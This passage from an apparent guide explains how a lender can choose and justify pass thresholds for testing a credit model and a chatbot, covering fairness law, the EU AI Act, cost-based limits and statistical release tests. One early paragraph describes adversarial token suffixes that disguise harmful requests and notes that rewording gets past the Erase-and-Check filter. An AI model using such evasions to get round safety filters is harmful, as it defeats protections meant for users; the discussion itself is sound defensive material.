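In BEAVER's experiments, a prompt can be labeled safe even if 10% of the model's responses to it break the rule. At that rate, 22 attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one violation. A limit of 10% for one response is therefore far too high for a chatbot that lets people retry.

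The lender can't judge the risk from retries using only the average failure rate. Suppose 1% of all responses break a rule. If every prompt fails 1% of the time, a person who repeats any prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one response that breaks the rule. If 1% of prompts always fail and the others never do, repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times leaves the chance at 1%, but anyone who finds a failing prompt gets such a response on the first try. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to sample several responses to each prompt or use a method like BEAVER that bounds each prompt's failure probability separately.

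Measuring very rare failures by plain sampling takes many responses, since ruling out a rate of one in a million requires about three million without a failure. Testers can reduce this number by testing suspicious prompts more often than they occur in practice and giving each failure less weight. If they draw those prompts 100 times too often, each failure counts as a hundredth of one. They can also record a score for every prompt, such as the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply, and extrapolate from the highest scores. The first method can badly underestimate the risk if the tester overlooks a kind of failure, and the second assumes that the pattern continues beyond the data. Both methods estimate how often failures happen in a given population of prompts, so neither shows the most an attacker could achieve.

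For that, the lender has to attack the chatbot as it would a classifier, and again an unsuccessful search proves little. A worst-case guarantee is possible for a filter in front of the model rather than for the model itself. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cite the example of Erase-and-Check, by Kumar and colleagues. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that the filter would block and adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions left after deleting the last token, the last two, and so on. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the disguise cannot work, whatever the added tokens are. However, the extra checks also give the filter more chances to block a harmless question, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead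 of adding to it.

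## Thresholds that law and standards set, and those they leave open

For most of the tests described so far, someone has to choose a limit, such as the lender's 5-point tolerance for a gap in approval rates. Laws and standards often require developers to test a model or publish a measurement, but they rarely specify what result is good enough.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known exception comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40%.

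An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to validate it by showing that it measures something the job requires. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that validation was complex and costly, which gave employers a strong incentive to stay above 80%.

The ratio takes no account of sample size, so it can disagree with a significance test. The usual test for two selection rates computes

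$$z=\frac{\hat p_A-\hat p_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the selection rate of both groups together. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) |
| Women selected | 23 of 50 (46%) | 5,700 of 10,000 (57%) |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.77 | 0.95 |
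| $z$ | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Four-fifths rule | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Significance test | Not significant | Significant |

The small employer would have met the rule by selecting one more woman, because 24 of 50 is 48%, exactly four-fifths of 60%. If both groups there had a true selection rate of 55%, one group's rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance about 15% of the time. At the large employer, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 trials. If the large employer had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 300 more of them.

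Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A program that checks only whether the ratio exceeds 0.8 does not account for these exceptions.

A limit on the ratio between two groups' rates can give a different result from a limit on the difference. The lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, a ratio of 0.90. That would satisfy a four-fifths rule, under which group B's rate could fall as low as 48%, but the 6-point gap exceeds the lender's own 5-point tolerance. The four-fifths rule becomes very lenient when most people are selected. Rates of 98% and 80% pass, although one group is refused ten times as often as the other. The rule becomes strict when few people are selected, and rates of 1% and 0.7% fail.

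An employer can raise its ratio without changing whom it hires. Suppose it hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. If 20 of the women it would have rejected never apply, it hires 20 of 80, and the ratio rises to 0.83. The guidelines make an exception for employers that discourage applicants, but a test that uses only the model's decisions cannot detect this. Raghavan and Kim consider such measures more dangerous as targets during development than for examining a practice afterwards, partly because developers can game them.

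### What a low ratio means in court

The four-fifths rule has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though some developers treat it as one. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 80% is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that puts one group at a disadvantage. Courts more often use significance tests, with a cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%, and some also ask whether the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

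Whatever test the court uses, the result settles only the first of three questions. If the plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer can defend it as job-related and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs. A fairness test can therefore show that a model needs a justification, but not that it is illegal.

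### The dispute over the guidelines

On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, starts from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. According to the opinion, nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit have a reason to adjust their results by race. The government may not discriminate by race itself, and the opinion argues that it may not pressure employers to do so either.

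The opinion's main example is the city of New Haven, which discarded a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better on it. To avoid such pressure, the opinion would treat a disparate impact only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination, with three limits:

- An employer need only show that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.
- The plaintiff must prove that this particular practice caused the gap.
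- The plaintiff must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

The opinion's specific objections are to the guidelines' demanding validation rules and the EEOC's support for affirmative action, not to the 80% cut-off.

Opponents answer that the law has never punished a statistical gap alone. The National Women's Law Center's guide to the opinion (2026) points out that an employer is liable only if it cannot justify the practice or refuses a better alternative. In 1991, Congress wrote this standard into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises the response from former EEOC leaders, who argue that Title VII has covered more than intentional discrimination since 1964, and that the Justice Department has no evidence that the standard pushes employers into decisions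 based on race. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal checks on automated hiring tools.

The opponents' first point does not fully answer the argument about incentives, since an employer might adjust its results just to avoid paying for a defence it would win. But the New Haven case is weak evidence that the law needs to change. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII by discarding the exam, so existing law already forbade the conduct feared in the opinion.

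Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, its own plan to rescind the guidelines, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published timetable, described in National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but such dates are only estimates.

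Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the statute, and the EEOC has said that it would not affect how other agencies use them. Workers could still sue, and states could still enforce their own laws. Private suits already matter more because the EEOC has largely stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* cites an internal memo in which the agency planned to close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. Employers would also lose the accepted method that the guidelines gave them for proving that a test is related to the job.

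An employer therefore still has good reason to measure selection rates, since even the Justice Department's opinion accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Adjusting a model until it reaches a chosen ratio is riskier, because the opinion treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A safer response to a gap is to find out which part of the model causes it and whether that part is related to the job. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) recommends this approach and warns that buying a hiring tool does not transfer the legal risk to the vendor.

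### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers far more properties than the four-fifths rule but sets no pass marks for them. It classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would apply to the lender's model if the lender operated in Europe. The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed:

- **Accuracy.** The system must reach an "appropriate" level, and the provider must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.
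- **Robustness and cybersecurity.** These must also be appropriate. The provider has to consider errors and faults as well as attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs.
- **Bias.** The provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act does not choose between demographic parity, equalized odds and the other fairness measures.
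- **Transparency.** The organisation that uses the system must be able to interpret its output. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask that organisation to explain the main elements of the decision.

Article 9 comes closest to setting a pass mark. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose. The lender would have to write down an acceptance threshold before testing but would choose the number itself.

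A single number would make little sense in a law that covers credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices. But without one, a provider can choose a lenient threshold, pass its own test and document the result carefully. A regulator would then have to argue that the threshold was not appropriate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

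The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. Once the Commission has officially listed such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October. Their programme also includes standards on robustness, cybersecurity and bias. These could make tests easier to compare, but a standard that has to cover many kinds of system may still leave the provider to decide what error rate is acceptable.

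### A ratio to publish in New York

New York City requires bias audits of automated screening tools but sets no threshold for passing them. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the four-fifths rule. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the ratio could help a plaintiff who sues under another law.

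If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the people selected. Suppose a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100, 65 men and 35 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

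### Rules for lenders

US banking regulators have also let the institutions they supervise set their own thresholds. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, which shaped how banks validate models. Banks were expected to evaluate a model's design and assumptions, keep monitoring it, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. People independent of the model's development were to challenge its assumptions and results. The guidance set no minimum accuracy. Regulators can replace such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check which version its supervisor currently applies.

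Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually used, so the law in effect requires the explanation to be faithful.

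The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, though it does not set the number a lender must give. The lender's interpretability specification, which allows at most four fields per refusal, fits this advice.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The scorecard in the section on interpretability gives 4 points for income, 2 for low debts, 2 for time in the job and 1 for owning a home. If people who only just passed, with 6 or 7 points, averaged 4 for income, 1.2 for debts, 0.8 for the job and 0.5 for the home, an applicant with no points would fall furthest short on income and next furthest on debts, so these would be the first two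 reasons.

A sufficient reason can differ from the result of comparing points. This applicant's high debts and short time in the job were together enough to guarantee refusal, but that explanation omits income, the largest shortfall. So a proof that some fields settle a decision may not identify the principal reasons the lender must disclose. Comparing points is also harder with a neural network, which assigns no separate points to each field. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it does not specify how a lender should measure the similarity.

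### International standards for testing

Voluntary standards from ISO/IEC describe testing in more detail than any of these laws do. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps a tester state what should remain stable and over which inputs, but the tester still chooses the perturbation radius. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 technical specification, covers ways to reduce bias in classification and regression models. Neither bias document sets a maximum gap between groups that applies to all systems.

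A claim that a model was "tested to ISO/IEC 24029-2" therefore gives little information without the radius, the inputs and the share of those inputs for which the proof succeeded. The lender should ask a vendor for all three, and for the fairness measure and tolerance used for any claim about bias.

| Property | Does a rule fix a number? | Does a rule require a measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No. | Yes. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to state accuracy and the metrics used. |
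| Robustness and security | No. | Yes. The same providers will have to test against thresholds they set themselves. |
| Group fairness | Only as a rule of thumb: 80% in US employment. | Yes, for automated hiring tools in New York City. The EU will require checks for bias but prescribes no measure. |
| Individual fairness | No. | No. Laws forbid treating people differently because of a protected attribute, but none of these rules requires a test on pairs of applicants. |
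| Interpretability | Only as advice: no more than four reasons for refused credit in the US. | No. US lenders must give accurate reasons but need not measure whether applicants understand them. |

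## How to choose an acceptable error threshold

The lender's specifications contain numbers that nobody has yet justified, such as the 5-point limit on the gap in approval rates. The law sets very few of these numbers and tests cannot determine them, so somebody at the lender has to choose the rest.

### The level, the margin and the risks

A pass mark depends on three choices that are easy to confuse. The tolerated level is the highest true failure rate the lender will accept, say 2%. The margin is the gap between that level and a failure rate low enough that the model should pass. If that rate is 1%, the margin is one percentage point. The risks of error are the chances the lender will accept of passing a model that fails 2% of the time and of rejecting one that fails 1% of the time. If each risk is 5%, the test needs about 1,570 cases and allows 22 failures, so the three choices together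 set the pass mark at 1.4%.

The tolerated failure rate depends on how much harm failures cause, and the accepted risks of a false pass and a false fail depend on which mistake is worse. The margin depends largely on budget, because a narrower margin requires more test cases. If the lender cuts the risk of a false pass from 5% to 1%, the sample grows to about 2,400, but the tolerated failure rate stays at 2%. A team that specifies only that "the failure rate must be below 2%" leaves the risks and the margin to whoever runs the test.

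### Why data cannot settle the choice

More testing lets the lender estimate a model's failure rate more precisely, but the lender must still decide what rate is acceptable. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that all of science has this problem. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a drug company needs much stronger evidence that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxin than a factory needs that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also noted that the usual significance levels, including 5%, are conventions with no rigorous theory behind them.

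One objection is that scientists can simply report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is, so the scientist still has to make the judgement. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the objection with the example of a batch of polio vaccine. The evidence that it contains no live virus might be good enough for a vet who treats monkeys but not for a doctor who treats children. Any standard the scientist uses to accept or reject the batch will be wrong for one of them, so the scientist should give both the same probability and let each decide. Jeffrey also denied that scientists have to accept hypotheses about probabilities, but conceded that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how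 evidence determines a probability.

Jeffrey's advice suits a vendor that sells one model to many customers. The vendor cannot know how serious a mistake would be for each of them, so it should publish the measured failure rate, the sample size and the confidence limits instead of declaring that the model passed. The lender, like the doctor, has to make a choice, in this case whether to release the model. Jeffrey's own rule for such choices is to take the action with the higher expected value, which requires the lender to put a value on each outcome. His reply therefore only changes who makes the value judgement.

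Some of these judgements come before anyone computes a failure rate. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, seven experts using new standards still disagreed and settled the doubtful slides by majority vote. A regulator who sees only the final count cannot undo the choice of how to classify doubtful growths. Counting them all as harmless would make dioxins look safer than they are, and counting them all as cancer would lead to needlessly strict rules.

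The lender makes a similar choice when it decides whether a borrower who repaid three months late counts as a default. If 300 of its 10,000 past borrowers repaid that late, the definition alone could change a model's measured error rate by up to 3 percentage points. The people who label the data should therefore know what the labels are for and write down how they treated doubtful cases.

Even a benchmark result that leads to no immediate decision can involve such risks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models did poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable may deprive people of effective help, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable may waste public money on systems that do not work. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists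 who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

Even so, some thresholds are plainly wrong once the lender has said what each mistake costs.

### Comparison with the model in use

If the lender already has a working model, it can require the new one to be about as good. For example, the old scorecard might make 600 wrong decisions on the 10,000 held-out applications and the new model 580.

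| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorecard right | 9,260 | 140 |
| Old scorecard wrong | 160 | 440 |

Only the 300 applications on which exactly one of them is wrong affect the comparison. With $b=140$ new errors, $c=160$ corrected ones and $n=10{,}000$ applications, the change in the error rate is $(b-c)/n$, or −0.20 percentage points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}\approx 0.173\text{ points}.$$

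The one-sided 95% upper limit on the change is $-0.20+1.645\times0.173$, or about +0.085 points. If the lender had treated the two error counts as coming from separate samples, the limit would have been +0.35 points.

These data show that the new model is not much worse than the old one. They do not show that it is better, since two equally accurate models would produce a difference at least this favourable about 12% of the time. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a new treatment is not worse by more than a stated margin. The new model easily passes such a test with a margin of 0.5 points.

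Choosing the margin is also a value judgement. If the lender handles 100,000 applications a year, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows up to 500 more wrong decisions a year. The lender might accept that for a model that is easier to explain or harder to attack, but a margin that large isn't justified for a new model without such an advantage.

Small losses can also add up over successive updates. An update that raises the true error rate by 0.2 points would pass this test slightly more than half the time, and ten such updates would add 2 points. The lender can prevent this by also comparing every new model with one fixed reference model.

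Comparing total errors can hide how they are distributed between groups. If all 140 new errors affected the 2,000 applicants in group B and all 160 corrections affected group A, the error rate in group B would rise by 7 percentage points. The same test should therefore run separately for each group. The comparison also assumes that the old scorecard was good enough. If it was not, a model that matches it is also inadequate.

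### Adding up the costs

The lender can also choose a limit based on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a bad loan costs it \$1,400 on average and a wrongful refusal \$600 in lost profit.

| | Bad loans | Wrongful refusals | Total errors | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorecard | 200 | 400 | 600 | \$520,000 |
| New model | 250 | 330 | 580 | \$548,000 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes but costs more. A limit on the error rate would not reflect this, because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Some firms avoid the problem by measuring business results directly. Booking.com judges its models by measures such as cancellations instead of prediction error, according to an account that Haakman and colleagues cite.

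These costs do not include harm to the applicant. If the lender decides that a wrongful refusal also does \$800 of harm to the person refused, each type of mistake costs \$1,400, and the new model becomes cheaper by \$28,000. The new model is cheaper whenever a wrongful refusal costs more than \$1,000 in total, so the lender only has to decide whether the total is above or below that amount. More repayment records will not help it decide how much weight to give an applicant's loss.

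The same prices determine the decision threshold. Approving an applicant with probability $p$ of repayment is worthwhile if $600p>1400(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed 0.7, the lender's current threshold. Including the applicant's loss would lower the threshold to 0.5. Openja and colleagues report that developers often choose the threshold that best balances measures such as precision and recall. This method also gives each kind of mistake a weight, though few people would notice this from the formula.

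The lender can use costs to set the chatbot's tolerated failure rate. If each automatic reply saves \$2 of staff time and each reply that wrongly promises a loan costs \$200 to put right, the chatbot breaks even when 1% of its replies contain such a promise. A 1% failure rate is therefore unacceptable, and the lender might consider 0.5% good.

Costs can also determine how much evidence the lender needs. Let $O$ be the odds, before testing, that the chatbot is unacceptable. Let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio of the test results, comparing an unacceptable chatbot with a good one, as in Wald's test. The lender should release it if

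$$O\,\Lambda\times(\text{cost of a false pass})<\text{cost of a false fail}.$$

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) likewise bases the standard of evidence on how many times worse a false pass is than a false fail, and calculates how many harmless replies are needed to meet it. Suppose a false pass is ten times worse. If the odds are even before testing, $\Lambda$ must fall to 0.1, which takes 458 prompts without a failure. If five out of six similar chatbots have turned out to be good, $\Lambda$ must fall to 0.5, which takes 138.

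One failure does not necessarily rule a model out. By Kaur's formula, one failure in 520 prompts still favours a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 7. That is enough evidence for the lender with the favourable track record, but not for the lender that started from even odds.

The rule also applies to attacks, so a high success rate does not make an attack a good test. In Kaur's illustration, if an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If it would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, one failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

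The method's main weakness is that the prior odds are often a guess, and a team that wants to release its model can choose a favourable one. The lender should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic guess and see whether the verdict changes.

### Limits from safety engineering

Engineers whose systems could kill people usually start from a level of risk that society will tolerate. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The lender could also set two limits for its chatbot, switching it off if the error rate is above 1%, accepting a rate below 0.1% and, in between, making every improvement that is worth its cost. Developers of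 the most advanced AI systems mostly set limits on capability instead, and take extra precautions when a system reaches them. A capability limit is a substitute for a limit on risk, since it does not specify how likely or how severe the harm would be.

Levy and Perl compare choosing a failure rate to setting a speed limit, which society does knowing that some people will still die in accidents. They want the public authority that sets the rate to publish its reasons, so that the people affected can contest it. They also propose a risk budget, which weights the failure rate under each condition by how often that condition occurs. Each condition also needs its own limit, because the budget allows a high failure rate under a rare condition. Suppose the chatbot's overall limit is 1%, and it fails on 0.5% of questions in English, which make up 95% of the total. If the rest are in Spanish, it could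 fail on 10.5% of them and stay within budget.

No feasible test can show that a system meets a very low limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. If the system processes ten inputs a second, it may fail on at most about 3 in a million billion of them.

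Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one by one. If the observed trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that we can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

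Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years.

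Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost exactly that distance. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads after releasing the cars, so the miles could not have informed the decision to release the cars. The calculation also assumes that nobody died and that the same system drove every mile. If developers update the software along the way, earlier versions' miles count only if the update made nothing worse.

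A very low threshold can easily require more evidence than is available, as Levy and Perl's case study shows. They propose to certify an automatic emergency brake to a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, using Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence, but they report no test results. Certification would take about 2.3 billion billion independent images, even if the model never failed. The exact limit would reduce this to 4.6 billion, but that number is for a failure rate per image, and a braking system processes many images an hour.

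The lender also cannot reach a very low error rate simply by combining two imperfect systems. If a model and a separate checking program each miss one bad case in 10,000, together they miss one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence by experiment at such low rates, and that experiments with separately written programs cast doubt on it. A simple rule is often better. The lender can write a few lines of ordinary code that refuse anyone with no income before the model runs, and then prove that the code works.

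### Tuning a model to a stated limit

Some methods adjust a system until it meets a limit on errors. Two of the best known are Learn then Test and conformal risk control, both by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. They usually adjust how cautious the system is. For example, the lender could let its model decide only the applications it is confident about and send the rest to loan officers. A lower confidence cut-off gives the officers less work but lets through more mistakes.

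Suppose a lender wants at most 5% of its automatic decisions to be wrong, with 95% confidence. Learn then Test requires each candidate cut-off to pass a statistical test. In a common version, the lender starts with the strictest cut-off and stops at the first failure.

| Confidence cut-off | Automatic decisions | Wrong | Upper 95% limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | Pass |
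| 0.90 | 2,000 | 66 | 4.0% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 3,000 | 141 | 5.4% | Fail, so stop |

The lender uses 0.90. Because the order is fixed, the lender can test each cut-off at the full 5%, as it would with a series of candidate models.

*ThinkJev* (2026) uses this method to decide when a language model's quick answer is good enough. With a 5% limit, one model answered 24.5% of the test questions this way, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a 1% limit it answered none this way, because passing takes about 300 independent cases even if the model makes no errors. Another model had a 10% limit and an error rate of 10.5%. This is consistent with the method, which allows a small chance of choosing a cut-off that exceeds the limit, and the difference was within sampling error. But a lender that must not exceed 10% should set a lower limit.

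Conformal risk control gives a guarantee about the average. Here the lender counts wrong automatic decisions as a share of all applications, so a stricter cut-off can never increase the count. If $\hat R$ is this share among $n$ past cases and $r$ is the limit, the lender picks the loosest cut-off for which

$$\frac{n\hat R+1}{n+1}\le r.$$

A lender with 999 cases and a 5% limit can allow 49 wrong automatic decisions. If many lenders followed this procedure, the probability of a wrong automatic decision on the next application would average at most 5% across them. A particular lender could still exceed 5% by chance, a risk that Learn then Test controls explicitly.

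Both methods take the limit as given. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language model grades answers, searches the web when it is unsure and gives no verdict if it is still unsure. The user supplies the highest acceptable error rate and the confidence level. The limit doesn't cover cases the system declines to judge. If the lender's model refers 10% of group A and 40% of group B to loan officers, it can meet its error limit while making group B wait longer for a decision. The lender needs a separate limit on referrals for each group.

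### The perturbation radius

The perturbation radius ε should be based on the changes that can occur to an input in practice. For an image from a car's camera, engineers can measure the sensor's noise. For a loan application, the lender should find out how far honest people misstate each field and how far a fraudster could alter it without detection. If staff compare stated income with payslips and reject any application that is off by more than 2%, then 2% is a sensible radius for income. A field that comes straight from a credit bureau needs no radius unless an attacker can change the bureau's records.

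Researchers often set the radius ε to 8/255 for small images because earlier papers did. This allows fair comparisons between methods but doesn't help choose a radius for loan models. A larger radius isn't always safer. A 20% rise in income should sometimes change a loan decision, so a model that never responds to one fails to use relevant information. Levy and Perl warn that a badly chosen ε produces a certificate of compliance with the wrong standard.

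The lender's robustness specification also allows up to 5% of applications to have a decision-changing edit. If loan officers review every such application, the lender can base this limit on how many they have time for. At 100,000 applications a year, 5% is about 20 each working day. If the officers can review only ten a day, the limit should be 2.5%.

### The fairness gap

The limit on a fairness gap can depend on how much harm the gap does and how small a gap the lender could achieve. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) defines risk by both the uncertainty and the severity of the consequences for something people value. The same gap can therefore be a larger risk in a model that affects more people. A 5-percentage-point gap means 100 fewer approvals among 2,000 applicants and 10,000 fewer among 200,000. Being refused a mortgage also does more harm than being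 refused a store card.

To find out what is attainable, the lender can train several models and compare them. Suppose three candidates have these true values.

| Candidate | Error rate | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 6 points |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2 points |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.5 points |

The old scorecard's error rate was 6.0%, and the lender accepts an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points, which excludes candidate 3. Candidate 2 is almost as accurate as candidate 1 and has a gap of 2 points instead of 6, so a 6-point gap is hard to justify. A 5-point limit on the gap excludes candidate 1 and leaves candidate 2 a margin of 3 points.

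The lender might prefer a limit of 3 points, but candidate 2 would then be too close to the limit for the lender's data to show that it complies. Even with a 5-point limit and 2,000 applicants from group B, candidate 2 would pass only about 78% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the lender would need about 4,700 such applicants. As the lender collects more data, it should lower the limit towards what it can achieve.

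### The tolerance for an explanation

Some explanations imitate the model, for example with a simple points rule. They need a tolerance δ, the largest allowed difference between the explanation's score and the model's. It is natural to choose δ relative to the distance between the model's score and the decision threshold. If the model gives an applicant 0.55 and the threshold is 0.7, any explanation score within 0.14 of the model's also leads to refusal. If the model's score is 0.69, the difference has to be below 0.01 to guarantee the same decision.

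The lender can choose a single δ from the scores of its past applicants. If 4% of them scored within 0.02 of the threshold, an explanation with δ = 0.02 gives the right decision for the other 96%, and loan officers can explain the rest. A tolerance that looks small on the scale from 0 to 1 may be useless if most applicants score between 0.65 and 0.75.

If the lender has to list the main reasons in order, the explanation must rank them correctly as well as get the decision right. If low income took 0.08 off an applicant's score and high debts took off 0.07, an explanation with an error of 0.02 in each figure could put them in the wrong order. The tolerance has to be smaller than half the smallest difference between reasons that the lender needs to rank.

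### A complete release test

The lender can now replace the placeholders. The table is for a model that handles 100,000 applications a year.

| Specification | Method | Passes if | Cases | If unclear | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy.** At most 0.5 points more errors than the old scorecard | Paired comparison | The upper 95% limit on the change is below +0.5 points | 10,000 | Keep the old scorecard | Head of credit risk |
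| **Group fairness.** Approval rates differ by less than 5 points | Two one-sided tests at 5% | The whole 90% interval is between −5 and +5 points | 8,000 from group A and 4,700 from group B | Keep the old scorecard and collect more data as planned | Compliance officer |
| **Individual fairness.** The protected attribute never changes a decision | Inspection of the model's inputs | The attribute is not among them | None | Fail | Compliance officer |
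| **Robustness.** At most 5% of future applications have a decision-changing edit of up to 2% in stated income | Attack, then a verifier | At most 460 applications lack a proof | 10,000 | Run the verifier longer, then fail | Head of fraud prevention |
| **Explanations.** For at least 99% of refusals, four fields or fewer settle the decision | A verifier that deletes fields one at a time | At most 30 refusals lack such a set | 4,120 refusals | Count "unknown" as lacking one | Head of complaints |
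| **No income, no loan** | A rule in ordinary code, before the model runs | A program proves the rule correct | None | Fail | Head of engineering |

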